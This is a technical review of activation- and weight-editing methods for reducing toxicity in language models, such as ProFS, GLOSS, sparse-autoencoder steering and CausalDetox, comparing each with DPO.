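Rodríguez and colleagues then added a penalty for every activation that the method changes, which pushes ω towards 1 and b towards 0 unless the change helps enough to outweigh the penalty. On Qwen-7B, leaving about 99% of the activations unchanged reduced toxicity roughly as much as changing all of them, and gave better perplexity and MMLU accuracy. The result held on average over three runs, but training ten times as long gradually damaged the model.

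So changing only a few activations can be enough, at least to halve an already low rate of toxic output. Yang and colleagues found that DPO works through small changes across most of the network. Both findings can hold, because a model may have many ways to lower toxicity. LinEAS with the penalty searches specifically for one that changes few activations, while DPO's loss contains no such penalty.

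The 1% figure also refers to inputs to the MLPs, not to MLP neurons. In Qwen-7B, LinEAS changes the normalised vector that enters each MLP. These vectors contain about 100,000 activations across all layers, so 1% is roughly 1,000. Each activation feeds into every neuron of the MLP that follows, so changing a few dozen per layer can slightly alter the activations of nearly all the neurons in that MLP.

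## What happens when a toxic subspace is projected out of the weights?

A developer can choose a few toxic directions, rather than neurons or activations, and stop every MLP neuron from writing along them. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He et al., 2024) introduces ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), which does this by editing a model's weights once, without training. With 500 sentence pairs, ProFS cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%, while DPO with 2,000 pairs cut it to 36.4%. But DPO can reach much lower scores than 36.4%, and ProFS usually raises perplexity more. ProFS also ignores which sentence in each pair is toxic, which makes it very resistant to labelling errors but limits what it can learn from preferences.

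A subspace is a better target than a list of neurons if toxic output comes from many small contributions. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They attribute these small drops to the remaining value vectors, which can still add up to a toxic direction.

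### From sentence pairs to edited weights

ProFS uses the pairs of harmless and toxic text that Lee and colleagues made for DPO. It runs both texts of a pair through the model and takes one internal state from each. In a web summary with the same title as the paper, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) specify that this is the state at the last token. For pair i, the method computes the difference

tᵢ = xᵢ(toxic) − xᵢ(harmless)

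and stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix T⁰. For GPT-2 medium and 500 pairs, T⁰ has 500 rows and 1,024 columns. The rest of the procedure treats each layer separately:

1. Average the harmless states to get a vector μ, and remove that direction from every row: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
2. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the k directions u₁, …, u_k along which the rows extend furthest. The matrix P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_ku_kᵀ projects onto the subspace they span.
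3. Replace the MLP's value weights W, whose columns are the value vectors, with (I − P)W.

The last step changes each value vector v to v − Pv. Because the MLP's output is a weighted sum of value vectors,

Σ mᵢ (I − P)vᵢ = (I − P) Σ mᵢvᵢ

so the edit has the same effect as projecting the subspace out of whatever the MLP writes, apart from a constant bias. It doesn't touch anything that attention heads or unedited layers have written along the same directions. It also removes pushes away from toxicity, including those from the anti-toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues found to be part of DPO's effect.

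On one GPU, editing GPT-2 medium took 16 seconds, compared with 187 seconds for DPO on the same 500 pairs. The edited model runs as fast as the original.

### Which directions are toxic

Uppaal and colleagues multiplied each direction by the vocabulary matrix to see which tokens it promotes. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, only two of the top four directions look toxic.

| Direction | Tokens it promotes most |
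|---|---|
| Mean of the harmless states, μ | commas, "and", "the", "in" |
| First singular direction | obscenities and slurs |
| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" |
| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" |

The first row explains step 1, called centring. ProFS removes the direction of ordinary harmless text from the data so that the later projection can't delete it from the weights. In statistics, centring usually means subtracting the average row of the data, but here that would remove the average difference between toxic and harmless text, which is probably the clearest toxic signal.

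Without centring, GPT-2's toxicity falls to 9.9%, but its perplexity rises from 29.7 to 94.9, and the model continues "The quick brown fox" with an invented species of urchin. With centring, toxicity is 26.8%, perplexity is 32.5, and the model completes the sentence correctly.

The 9.9% mostly reflects broken text. Uppaal and colleagues report that μ is nearly identical to the first singular direction of the uncentred differences. If they kept k at 2, the uncentred edit removed one direction associated with common words and only one toxic direction. In the example they print, the model with this edit still completes "Holy" with an obscenity.

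### Why subtraction should isolate toxicity

The theory behind ProFS is a factor model, which treats each internal state as a sum of hidden components. For one pair of texts, it assumes

toxic state = aμ + Bf + Cs + n

harmless state = a′μ + Cs + n′

The μ terms represent frequent words. The columns of B are toxic directions, and f holds the amount of each in the toxic text. Cs is the context, meaning roughly what the text is about, and n and n′ are noise. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the context, and projecting out μ removes the frequent words. This leaves

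t = B*f + noise

where B* is B without its component along μ. If there were no noise, the top k singular directions would span exactly this toxic subspace.

With noise, Uppaal and colleagues give an upper bound on the error. The gap between the estimated subspace and the true one is at most a constant times the size of the noise, divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction in the data. For a single toxic direction and purely random noise, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

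1/√N + 1/√D

where N is the number of pairs and D is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, this sum is 0.17 with 50 pairs, 0.08 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000, so extra pairs soon stop helping much. The measured results follow a similar pattern. Toxicity was 40.7% with five pairs, 30.6% with 50, 26.8% with 500 and 26.6% with 1,000.

The assumption that both texts in a pair share a context is weak. They begin with the same words but can then go in different directions. In one example, the harmless version describes a short film that turns into interviews with artists and musicians, while the toxic version compares the film to a dumpster fire. The third and fourth directions in GPT-2 represent topics, so some context evidently remains after the subtraction. The bound doesn't rule this out, because a topic that recurs across many pairs isn't random noise, and more data would only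 make it easier to detect.

### Results compared with DPO

Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs to edit each of five models and trained the same models with DPO on 2,000 pairs. They graded continuations of the challenge prompts with Detoxify and averaged the results over three random samples of pairs. Four of the models are base models. The fifth, Mistral-SFT, is a version of Mistral-7B that other developers had already fine-tuned on example answers.

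| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity before | After DPO | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00% | 36.36% | 26.83% | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.45% | 36.42% | 30.40% | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT-7B | 33.45% | 23.96% | 26.03% | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.47% | 45.31% | 43.49% | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.31% | 43.67% | 37.36% | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

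ProFS reduces toxicity by amounts ranging from 6% on OPT to 44% on GPT-2. Perplexity rises by 7% to 10% on every model except OPT, where it falls.

DPO outperforms ProFS only on Mistral-SFT, the one model with earlier fine-tuning. That fine-tuning had already reduced toxicity from 42.45% to 33.45%. ProFS then reduced the remaining toxicity by 22%, compared with 28% on the base Mistral, while DPO's reduction was twice as large on the fine-tuned model as on the base model. One pair of models is not enough to establish a general difference, but the result shows that the subspace edit still reduces toxicity after supervised fine-tuning.

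Uppaal and colleagues checked for wider damage by averaging scores on seven tests of reading, common sense and science knowledge. ProFS changed the average by less than a point on Mistral-SFT, OPT and GPT-J. On Mistral-7B, they report a drop from 64.23 to 63.59. But the seven individual scores listed in the paper average 63.18, so the drop was about a point. The largest single loss was on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy fell from 73.95% to 70.96%.

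The DPO results in the table are surprisingly poor. DPO cut toxicity by only 24% on GPT-2 medium and 14% on Mistral-7B, while ProFS cut it by 44% and 28%. Yang and colleagues, who trained on pairs from the same source and also used Detoxify, achieved 61% and 62% with DPO on the same models. The two teams' tests weren't identical, but the gaps are large. Uppaal and colleagues' smaller training set is a likely cause, since Lee and colleagues needed about 6,700 pairs for DPO to converge. On the larger models, Uppaal and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights.

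The evidence supports only the claim that ProFS works much better than DPO when data are scarce. With 50 preference pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 47.4%. DPO is probably the better choice for a developer with thousands of pairs and time to train.

### Why flipped labels hardly matter

People often disagree about what is toxic, so some pairs will be mislabeled. Uppaal and colleagues simulated this by swapping the labels in a random share of 500 pairs for GPT-2. With 10% of pairs flipped, toxicity after DPO rose from 37.6% to 42.1%, and with half flipped it reached 51.4%, higher than the unedited model's 48.0%. Toxicity after ProFS stayed between 26.5% and 28.2% throughout.

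This follows from how singular value decomposition works. The directions it returns are the eigenvectors of

TᵀT = Σ tᵢtᵢᵀ

Swapping the two texts in pair i turns tᵢ into −tᵢ. Since (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ, the sum, the directions and P all stay the same.

Suppose four pairs differ by 2, 3, 2 and 3 along a toxic direction, so that the average difference is 2.5 and the sum of squares is 26. Flipping the second and third pairs changes the differences to 2, −3, −2 and 3, which average zero, but the sum of squares is still 26. ProFS relies only on the squares, so the flips don't affect it. They do affect DPO because, like any method that learns which text people prefer, it relies on the signs.

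The proof treats μ as fixed, which isn't quite true. ProFS estimates μ from the texts labelled harmless, and a flipped pair puts a toxic text among them. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the estimate becomes approximately

μ + p d

where d is the average toxic state minus the average harmless one. Centring then removes a little of the toxic signal along with the common words. The effect should be small, because the toxic and harmless averages point in almost exactly the same direction in every layer of GPT-2. The measured rise from 26.8% to 28.2% with half the labels flipped is within the variation between runs.

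By the same argument, flipping every label would leave the ProFS edit practically the same, as Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. ProFS finds the main ways the two texts in each pair differ and removes both ends of each one. This is fine for swearing, since a model can do without that whole axis. For a preference such as detailed answers over vague ones, the projection can make the model's outputs vary less along that axis, but it has no way to favour detail.

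Uppaal and colleagues nonetheless report good results on broader preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset whose preferred answers come from GPT-4. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the edited Mistral's answers beat the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Since the edit doesn't use the preference labels, it would be worth finding out why its answers won, and whether the same edit works when both the preferred and the rejected answers have a distinctive style.

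The noise test also covers only one kind of error and one version of DPO. In real preference data, noise comes from annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions, and careless or hostile feedback, according to *RE-PO*, a paper on noise-tolerant tuning methods. Some of these errors produce pairs in which neither text is toxic, and the sign argument doesn't help with those. Lee and colleagues' data already contain a few such pairs, including one whose "toxic" continuation is a news item about netball. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu et al., 2025) introduces a DPO variant, Dr. DPO, and reports better text and accuracy with both noisy and clean data. Comparing ProFS with Dr. DPO would be a harder test.

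### Is ProFS a denoised step of DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates a single DPO update with the noise removed. To derive this, they replace the language model with a much simpler one, in which a single weight matrix W turns an internal state x into a prediction:

π(y|x) ∝ exp( e_y · Wx )

where e_y is token y's row in the vocabulary matrix. At the start of training, before the model has moved away from the reference model, they find that the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to

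−Σ ( e_y₊ x₊ᵀ − e_y₋ x₋ᵀ )

where y₊ is the harmless token, y₋ is the toxic one, and x₊ and x₋ are the states that precede them. If the states follow the factor model, this gradient contains the toxic directions B, mixed with frequent-word, context and noise terms. DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise, while singular value decomposition separates the toxic directions from it in one go.

The derivation has two serious problems. The first is that it considers only one predicted token, "for simplicity". But both continuations in a DPO pair follow the same prompt, so for the first token x₊ and x₋ are the same state x, and the gradient reduces to

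−Σ ( e_y₊ − e_y₋ ) xᵀ

This does not contain the difference between toxic and harmless states that ProFS uses. Such differences appear only from the second token onwards. The derivation requires the model's normalising constants to cancel, but by then they depend on two different states and no longer do.

The second problem is that the argument doesn't distinguish directions in W's inputs from directions in its outputs. In the gradient, B comes from xᵀ on the right, so it describes the inputs that W responds to. But ProFS multiplies W by I − P on the left, which removes directions from W's outputs.

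The label-noise result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that ProFS acts as a denoised DPO step. With half of the labels flipped, the useful part of DPO's average gradient cancels out, so removing the noise would leave almost nothing. Yet ProFS makes nearly the same edit as it does without the flips.

Some empirical evidence connects ProFS to DPO. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradient G for GPT-2's value weights and measured the share of its length inside the ProFS subspace, ‖PG‖/‖G‖. The ratio was well above that of a random matrix, higher in later layers, and higher with 128 preference pairs than with 8. But it was always below one half, so less than a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the subspace.

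The one-token formula suggests a simpler reason for this overlap. The left side of the gradient consists of harmless tokens' vectors minus toxic tokens' vectors, and the top ProFS directions promote obscenities. Both methods therefore act on the output directions that raise or lower the scores of swearwords, which is a much looser relationship than the one in the paper's title. This explanation also fits the finding that both methods make obscenities less likely and frequent tokens more likely, with each edited layer adding slightly to the effect.

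### Choosing k and the layers

The developer has to choose k, the number of directions to remove. In the web summary, Uppaal and colleagues warn that removing too few leaves toxicity behind, while removing too many can damage useful abilities or elements of style. They first used ScreeNot, a statistical method that estimates how many singular values stand out from noise. Its estimate was usually two or three and occasionally four or five. ScreeNot isn't designed to find toxic directions, so they used it to narrow the range and then chose k by cross-validation. They settled on k = 2 for GPT-2 and k = 10 for every other model. Ten was the maximum they allowed ScreeNot to consider and at least twice its estimates.

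The choice of layers matters even more. For GPT-2, they compared five ranges:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1 to 24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 1 to 10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5 to 15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10 to 20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15 to 24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Editing only the first ten layers makes the model much more toxic. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to early layers processing basic syntax and meaning, and later layers handling more complex concepts. (The main text says that the GPT-2 edit starts at layer 11, but the main results match the last row of this table exactly, so it evidently started at layer 15.)

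*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, reports which words the method's top direction promotes in each layer of GPT-2. In the first two layers, it promotes words such as "Painter", "proper" and "court". In the middle layers, it promotes mostly obscenities. In the last layers, it promotes single letters and common words such as "and" and "the". Editing the early layers therefore removes ordinary content. An edit that runs through layer 24 probably removes some basic grammar too, which may be why editing layers 15 to 24 raises perplexity more than editing layers 10 to 20.

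### One subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues explain these failures by adding a strength factor to the toxic term of the factor model. Where a layer hardly represents toxicity, the difference between paired texts is mostly noise, and singular value decomposition returns the largest component of that noise. Their method, GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression), therefore builds a single subspace for the whole model. It collects the top directions from every layer and scores each by how many of its top tokens are on a list of bad words. It then discards the low-scoring directions, finds the main axes of the rest, and projects these axes out of the value weights in the chosen layers.

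They tested both methods on newer base models. The table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | None | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.60) | 0.392 (11.28) | 0.317 (12.47) | 0.253 (11.38) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 (9.67) | 0.292 (9.92) | 0.227 (10.75) | 0.214 (10.14) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.71) | 0.275 (10.71) | 0.296 (11.59) | 0.245 (11.16) |
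| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 (15.76) | 0.291 (15.16) | 0.231 (18.76) | 0.228 (17.37) |

Duan and colleagues provide independent evidence that ProFS reduces toxicity, with reductions of 30% to 52%. ProFS also did more damage in their tests than in the original ones, raising perplexity by 11% to 19%. On Llama, a measure of variety in the generated text fell from 5.44 to 4.24, which suggests more repetition. Duan and colleagues describe the first step only as mean-centring, so their ProFS may not match the original exactly.

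GLOSS does less damage and produces the lowest toxicity on all four models, although its advantage over ProFS on Gemma is negligible. It edits more layers than ProFS on the two Qwen models, which may account for some of the difference.

The choice of subspace matters. In a control that the original paper lacks, Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one. Toxicity changed by no more than 0.014 on any of the four models, while perplexity rose on all of them, most on Qwen3-8B, where it went from 10.60 to 13.83.

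Their evidence that the toxic directions are shared by all layers is weaker. They took a toxic direction d from a middle layer and added 100 times that direction to an average state x from the first or last layer. The top tokens turned into obscenities. But the token scores after the shift are

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

and they had already established that Ed ranks obscenities highest. With a multiplier of 100, the second term can easily swamp the first whatever layer x comes from, so the test doesn't show that the first layer uses this direction. The similarity between directions from different layers is better evidence. In GPT-2, the five most toxic ones, all from layers 14 to 21, are almost parallel.

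### What else the projection may delete

*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) warns that removing a toxic subspace may also remove neutral or important information. The paper, which proposes rewriting toxic answers with a second model, tests only a simplified version of ProFS, but the token lists make its concern plausible. The second direction in GPT-2 promotes "really" and "kinda" as well as "damn", so removing it probably makes the model's style more formal. The third direction in layer 16 includes "genitals", "illegally" and "sexually", so raising k to 3 could make the model worse at writing about medicine or crime.

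The larger models may be at greater risk of losing non-toxic content because the method removes ten directions from them (k = 10). In layer 14 of GPT-2, the directions already represent ordinary topics from the third onward. Uppaal and colleagues don't list the ten directions they removed from Mistral. Their seven ability tests would probably miss a loss of informal style or of vocabulary for sensitive subjects.

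In a test, the edited Mistral could still discuss offensive language. It answered a question about the history of a common swearword and explained why slurs hurt people. So the edit doesn't erase the concepts, although both prompts spelled out the offensive words, and the model's unedited attention heads could have helped to copy them.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested a Mistral model, edited using the HH-Golden pairs, on harmful requests that contain no offensive words. When asked how to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords, the edited model replied, "You can't, but you can certainly try", and added that the user would probably succeed but get caught. Uppaal and colleagues count this as a refusal. The unedited model also began by saying that it couldn't be done, then explained how encryption protects websites.

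## Do sparse autoencoder features or attention heads isolate toxicity better than neurons?

Projecting out a subspace also removes anything else in it, such as informal style or sensitive topics. Sparse autoencoders should separate toxicity from these better, because researchers train them to split a model's internal state into features with narrower meanings. But zeroing a toxicity feature in Gemma-2-2B lowers the toxicity score by only 0.05 to 0.08. Pushing the internal state far past zero lowers it much more. Similarly, switching off attention heads reduces toxicity moderately, and steering them reduces it more. The evidence doesn't show that features or heads isolate toxicity cleanly, although a single feature seems to have a larger effect on toxicity in Gemma than a few hundred toxic neurons.

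### How an autoencoder separates overlapping content

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state x as x̂, a sum of feature directions dⱼ weighted by their strengths fⱼ(x). Its encoder computes the strengths:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

There are many more features than numbers in x, so x can be rebuilt in many different ways. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for complexity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

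Older versions charge for the total strength of the features instead of their number.

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream represents insults along (1, 0), complaints along (0.6, 0.8) and medical terms along (−0.6, 0.8). A harmless complaint of strength 2 gives the state (1.2, 1.6). A linear probe along the insult direction gives 1.2 for this state, and projecting that direction out leaves (0, 1.6), which damages the complaint. A sparse autoencoder's encoder that takes the dot product of the state with each direction gets 1.2 for insults, 2 for complaints and 0.56 for medical terms. If it sets anything below 1.5 to zero, only the complaint feature stays active, so zeroing the insult feature leaves the complaint unchanged.

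The same state could also be a mixture of insults at 2.4 and medical terms at 2. The penalty on active features favours the simpler explanation, a single complaint feature. That is usually sensible, but the loss doesn't require features to match human concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites measurements in which autoencoder features had less mixed meanings than individual neurons did, which gives the idea some support.

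### Toxic features in GPT-2 and Gemma

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tested the idea on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the residual stream. They ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each autoencoder and picked either the five features that activated most strongly or the ten that fired on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer.

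They compared zeroing a feature's strength with steering, which subtracts a fixed amount of the feature's direction:

x → x − s Mⱼ dⱼ

Here Mⱼ is the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, and s is a chosen strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Constant steering applies this change at every token. Input-level steering does the same, but only if some token in the text activates a toxic feature. Token-level steering changes only the tokens that activate one.

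The tests used the 1,199 challenge prompts and Detoxify. The table shows how the choice of feature affected the results.

| Features chosen by | Fall from zeroing, GPT-2 | Fall from zeroing, Gemma | Gemma's score at s = 2.5, layer 10 | Gemma's score at s = 2.5, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.08 | about 0.11 | about 0.11 |
| Strongest activation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

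DPO lowered toxicity more than zeroing did in both models. Constant steering with the features in the first row outperformed DPO, ProFS and the other baselines in Gemma at strengths of 1.5 and above. Layer 10 looks almost as good as layer 20 with one feature and much worse with another, so a comparison of layers depends partly on the choice of features.

In GPT-2, steering against one layer-5 feature brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5. That result is worth very little, because nearly all of GPT-2's continuations were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, according to fluency ratings that Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini give to 250 continuations. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before under constant steering, even at full strength. The experiment can't show whether this is because Gemma is larger or because its autoencoder uses a different activation function.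 *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses the separate problem of predicting such damage.

Scores on seven standard language tests barely changed. The largest drops at full strength were about 6% for GPT-2, on a test of yes-or-no questions, and about 2% for Gemma. Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering preserves the models' knowledge, which may be right for Gemma. But GPT-2 scored nearly as well at a strength that made its writing incoherent, so these tests are a poor guide to whether a model still works.

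### Why zeroing does less than steering

If a feature contained most of a model's toxicity, zeroing it should remove most of the toxic output. Yang and colleagues measured a toxicity score of 0.488 for the unmodified Gemma-2-2B with the same prompts and classifier. Relative to that baseline, zeroing reduced toxicity by about 10% to 16%, and the strongest steering reduced it by more than three-quarters.

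Steering subtracts far more than the feature was contributing. Goyal and colleagues found that their best features were active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. They tried scaling the subtraction by a feature's average activation, or by the average plus two standard deviations, but both values were too close to zero to have much effect.

If a feature has a maximum activation of 40 and reaches 10 on an insult and 0 on ordinary words, zeroing it subtracts 10 at the insult and nothing elsewhere. Constant steering at a strength of 2.5 subtracts 100 (2.5 times the maximum) from every token, which leaves −90 at the insult and −100 elsewhere. The encoder never produces negative activations, so the autoencoder gives no interpretation of these values. They may make the model polite, or they may only make many words unlikely.

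Token-level steering helps separate the effect of subtracting more from the effect of subtracting at every token. With features chosen by number of tokens, it worked nearly as well as constant steering in Gemma's layer 20, so most of the gain there seems to come from the amount subtracted. In GPT-2, token-level steering did worse than input-level steering by 0.05 to 0.12, so changing harmless-looking tokens mattered too. The comparison is imperfect because token-level steering can subtract several features at once, whereas constant steering uses only the single best one.

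Zeroing the feature has only a small effect, so the success of steering is weak evidence that the feature isolates toxicity. Steering along a direction can reduce insults even if the model's own insults depend mostly on something else. The paper also doesn't compare the feature with random features steered equally strongly. The feature may still be important despite the small effect of zeroing, because later layers can add toxicity again after the edit and other features can carry the same content.

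### One concept, many features

In Gemma, steering with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with one of about 16,000. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Adding the directions of all the toxic features in a layer reduced the gap to 0.01.

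Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found a related problem with automatic selection. They ranked Gemma's features by how much their average activation differed between contrasting examples. The fourth and fifth features concern anger and vulgar sexual language, but the top three have descriptions about art and design, perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. Those descriptions may be inaccurate because they are also generated automatically. Still, a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a feature is about toxicity.

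Their remedy is to add features whose directions are close to those of the highest-ranked ones. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the detoxification success rate from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 71.4% for a probe direction and 62.8% for the unmodified model. On Gemma-2-2B, the best version reached 75.5%, compared with 70.8% for the difference between average toxic and non-toxic states. Autoencoder features can give a better steering direction than a probe or a difference of averages. But Liu and colleagues used between 100 and 1,500 features, so these results don't show that switching off a single feature would remove toxicity.

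Feature choice also matters outside toxicity. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, found that simple methods steer models better than autoencoders do. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled features using tagged forum posts, steering with them came close to AxBench's result for light fine-tuning, though a written instruction still worked better.

### Applying base-model features to a tuned model

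Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if one trained on a base model also worked on the aligned version. Goyal and colleagues applied the features from base Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-2B-IT, which Google tuned to follow instructions. Its toxicity score was 0.31 without steering. Constant steering lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06 to 0.19 at layer 20 across the five steering strengths. The best score was about 0.12, close to the best for base Gemma.

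This is good evidence that the toxic directions survive instruction tuning in a usable form, but it isn't evidence that the features still detect toxicity. Constant steering never uses the encoder and subtracts the same vector whatever the text contains. Fluency isn't reported for this test, so some of the reduction in toxicity at high steering strengths could come from damaged text.

A smaller test does use the encoder. They asked the tuned model about the history of a swearword and why slurs are harmful, while applying token-level steering at strengths of 1 and 2. They judged that the model answered much as before, but with some offensive words censored or altered. This suggests that the features still respond to toxic words after tuning, though they checked too few answers to show how reliably.

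### Flipping attention heads

An autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't separate what attention heads wrote from what MLPs wrote. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) studied the heads of Mistral-7B directly. They collected toxic words from the model's own responses and took the rows for those words from the vocabulary matrix. They ranked each head by how much of the variation in its output these rows could reproduce, and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Like strong steering, this does more than remove a head's contribution, because it subtracts that contribution twice.

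On *RealToxicityPrompts*, flipping 8 heads reduced the number of toxic responses by 17%, flipping 16 reduced it by 33%, and flipping 32, about 3% of Mistral's 1,024 heads, reduced it by 34%. On a second set of prompts, designed to provoke abuse, flipping 32 heads reduced the number by 51%. Flipping heads also lowered the frequency of toxic words that Basile and colleagues hadn't used to select the heads.

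Flipping 32 random heads from the same layers raised the count by 13% on the first set of prompts and lowered it by 5% on the second, so the choice of heads matters. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) suggests that the random choice may disrupt heads that favour harmless text, because it excludes the toxic ones.

### Necessary and sufficient heads

Basile's ranking depends on which words a head promotes. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead try to estimate whether a head causes toxicity, using the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

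Suppose a researcher runs ten prompts with an attention head on and again with it off. Four prompts produce toxic text only with the head on, one produces toxic text both times, and five produce harmless text both times.

- The probability of necessity is the share of toxic texts written with the head on that would become harmless with it off, here 4/5.
- The probability of sufficiency is the share of harmless texts written with the head off that would become toxic with it on, here 4/9.
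- The PNS is the share of all prompts on which the head makes the difference in both directions, here 4/10.

A head that only detects abuse can have a PNS of zero even if it predicts toxic output perfectly, because switching it off doesn't change the output.

Researchers can't run every head both ways on every text cheaply, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from ordinary activations. They fit a linear model that predicts a toxicity label from the head's output z and a set of 32 numbers c, which a second network computes from all the heads together. These numbers are meant to capture shared influences such as topic and style. If aᵢ is the head's contribution to the prediction for sentence i and bᵢ is the contribution of c, both measured from their averages, then

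score = (1/2σ²) Σ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ)

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. They select the heads with the highest scores.

This score is much less causal than its name suggests. It is computed without switching any head off, and its labels describe input sentences rather than text the model generates. The sum also equals Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σbᵢ², so when a head's output varies with the topic, the shared part counts toward the head's score, even though the method aims to discount the topic. The paper disclaims full causal identification and relies on experiments to support its choice of heads.

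Switching off the 36 attention heads with the highest PNS scores, out of 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, lowered toxicity by only 16%, from 0.250 to 0.209, and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off the 36 heads whose outputs best classify toxicity lowered it only to 0.239, and switching off just the top 12 of those raised it to 0.258. So heads that detect toxicity well can have little to do with producing it, and this distinction also matters for detector neurons.

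### CausalDetox against inference-time intervention

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues shifted the selected heads' outputs away from toxicity instead of removing the heads. They moved each head's output by a multiple of the average difference between its outputs on non-toxic and toxic sentences. The baseline, inference-time intervention (ITI), makes the same kind of shift but chooses heads by classification accuracy, so the comparison mostly tests the choice of heads.

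Computing the shift requires pairs of sentences that differ in toxicity and little else. Some pairs came from ParaTox, a benchmark built for this study. Another model, Vicuna-13B, wrote a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each sentence in a set drawn from two existing collections, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. Other pairs came from ParaDetox, in which people rewrote toxic sentences politely. The table gives Detoxify scores with no intervention, with ITI and with CausalDetox.

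| Model | ToxiGen pairs | Implicit Hate pairs | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 / 0.208 / 0.183 | 0.299 / 0.236 / 0.214 | 0.475 / 0.379 / 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 / 0.164 / 0.139 | 0.228 / 0.195 / 0.155 | 0.387 / 0.358 / 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 / 0.133 / 0.121 | 0.236 / 0.217 / 0.194 | 0.310 / 0.283 / 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 / 0.173 / 0.152 | 0.283 / 0.167 / 0.145 | 0.456 / 0.435 / 0.381 |

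CausalDetox beats ITI in all twelve comparisons, lowering the toxicity score by an average of 0.073, compared with 0.047 for ITI. The paper's claim of "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" refers to the largest gap, 0.0534 on Qwen-7B. Many of the gaps are within the variation between the two halves of the data, but CausalDetox is unlikely to have won all twelve by chance.

A control with random heads is also convincing. The control used a variant that computes a separate shift for each input from the training pairs most similar to it. On the ToxiGen pairs, this variant lowered Llama's score from 0.250 to 0.173 with PNS heads, to 0.204 with the classifier's heads and to 0.245 with random heads.

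However, the number of heads needs careful tuning. On ParaDetox, shifting 5 heads in Mistral lowered toxicity to 0.248, but shifting 10 at the same strength left it at 0.306, almost the original score. Shifting 18 lowered it to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.4 to 71.8. If the ranking reliably identified the heads responsible for toxicity, going from 5 heads to 10 should not undo most of the benefit. The evidence for larger models is also weak. The paper cites Vicuna-13B as confirmation, but toxicity there fell only from 0.213 to 0.204 at best, and the table labels the method as ITI.

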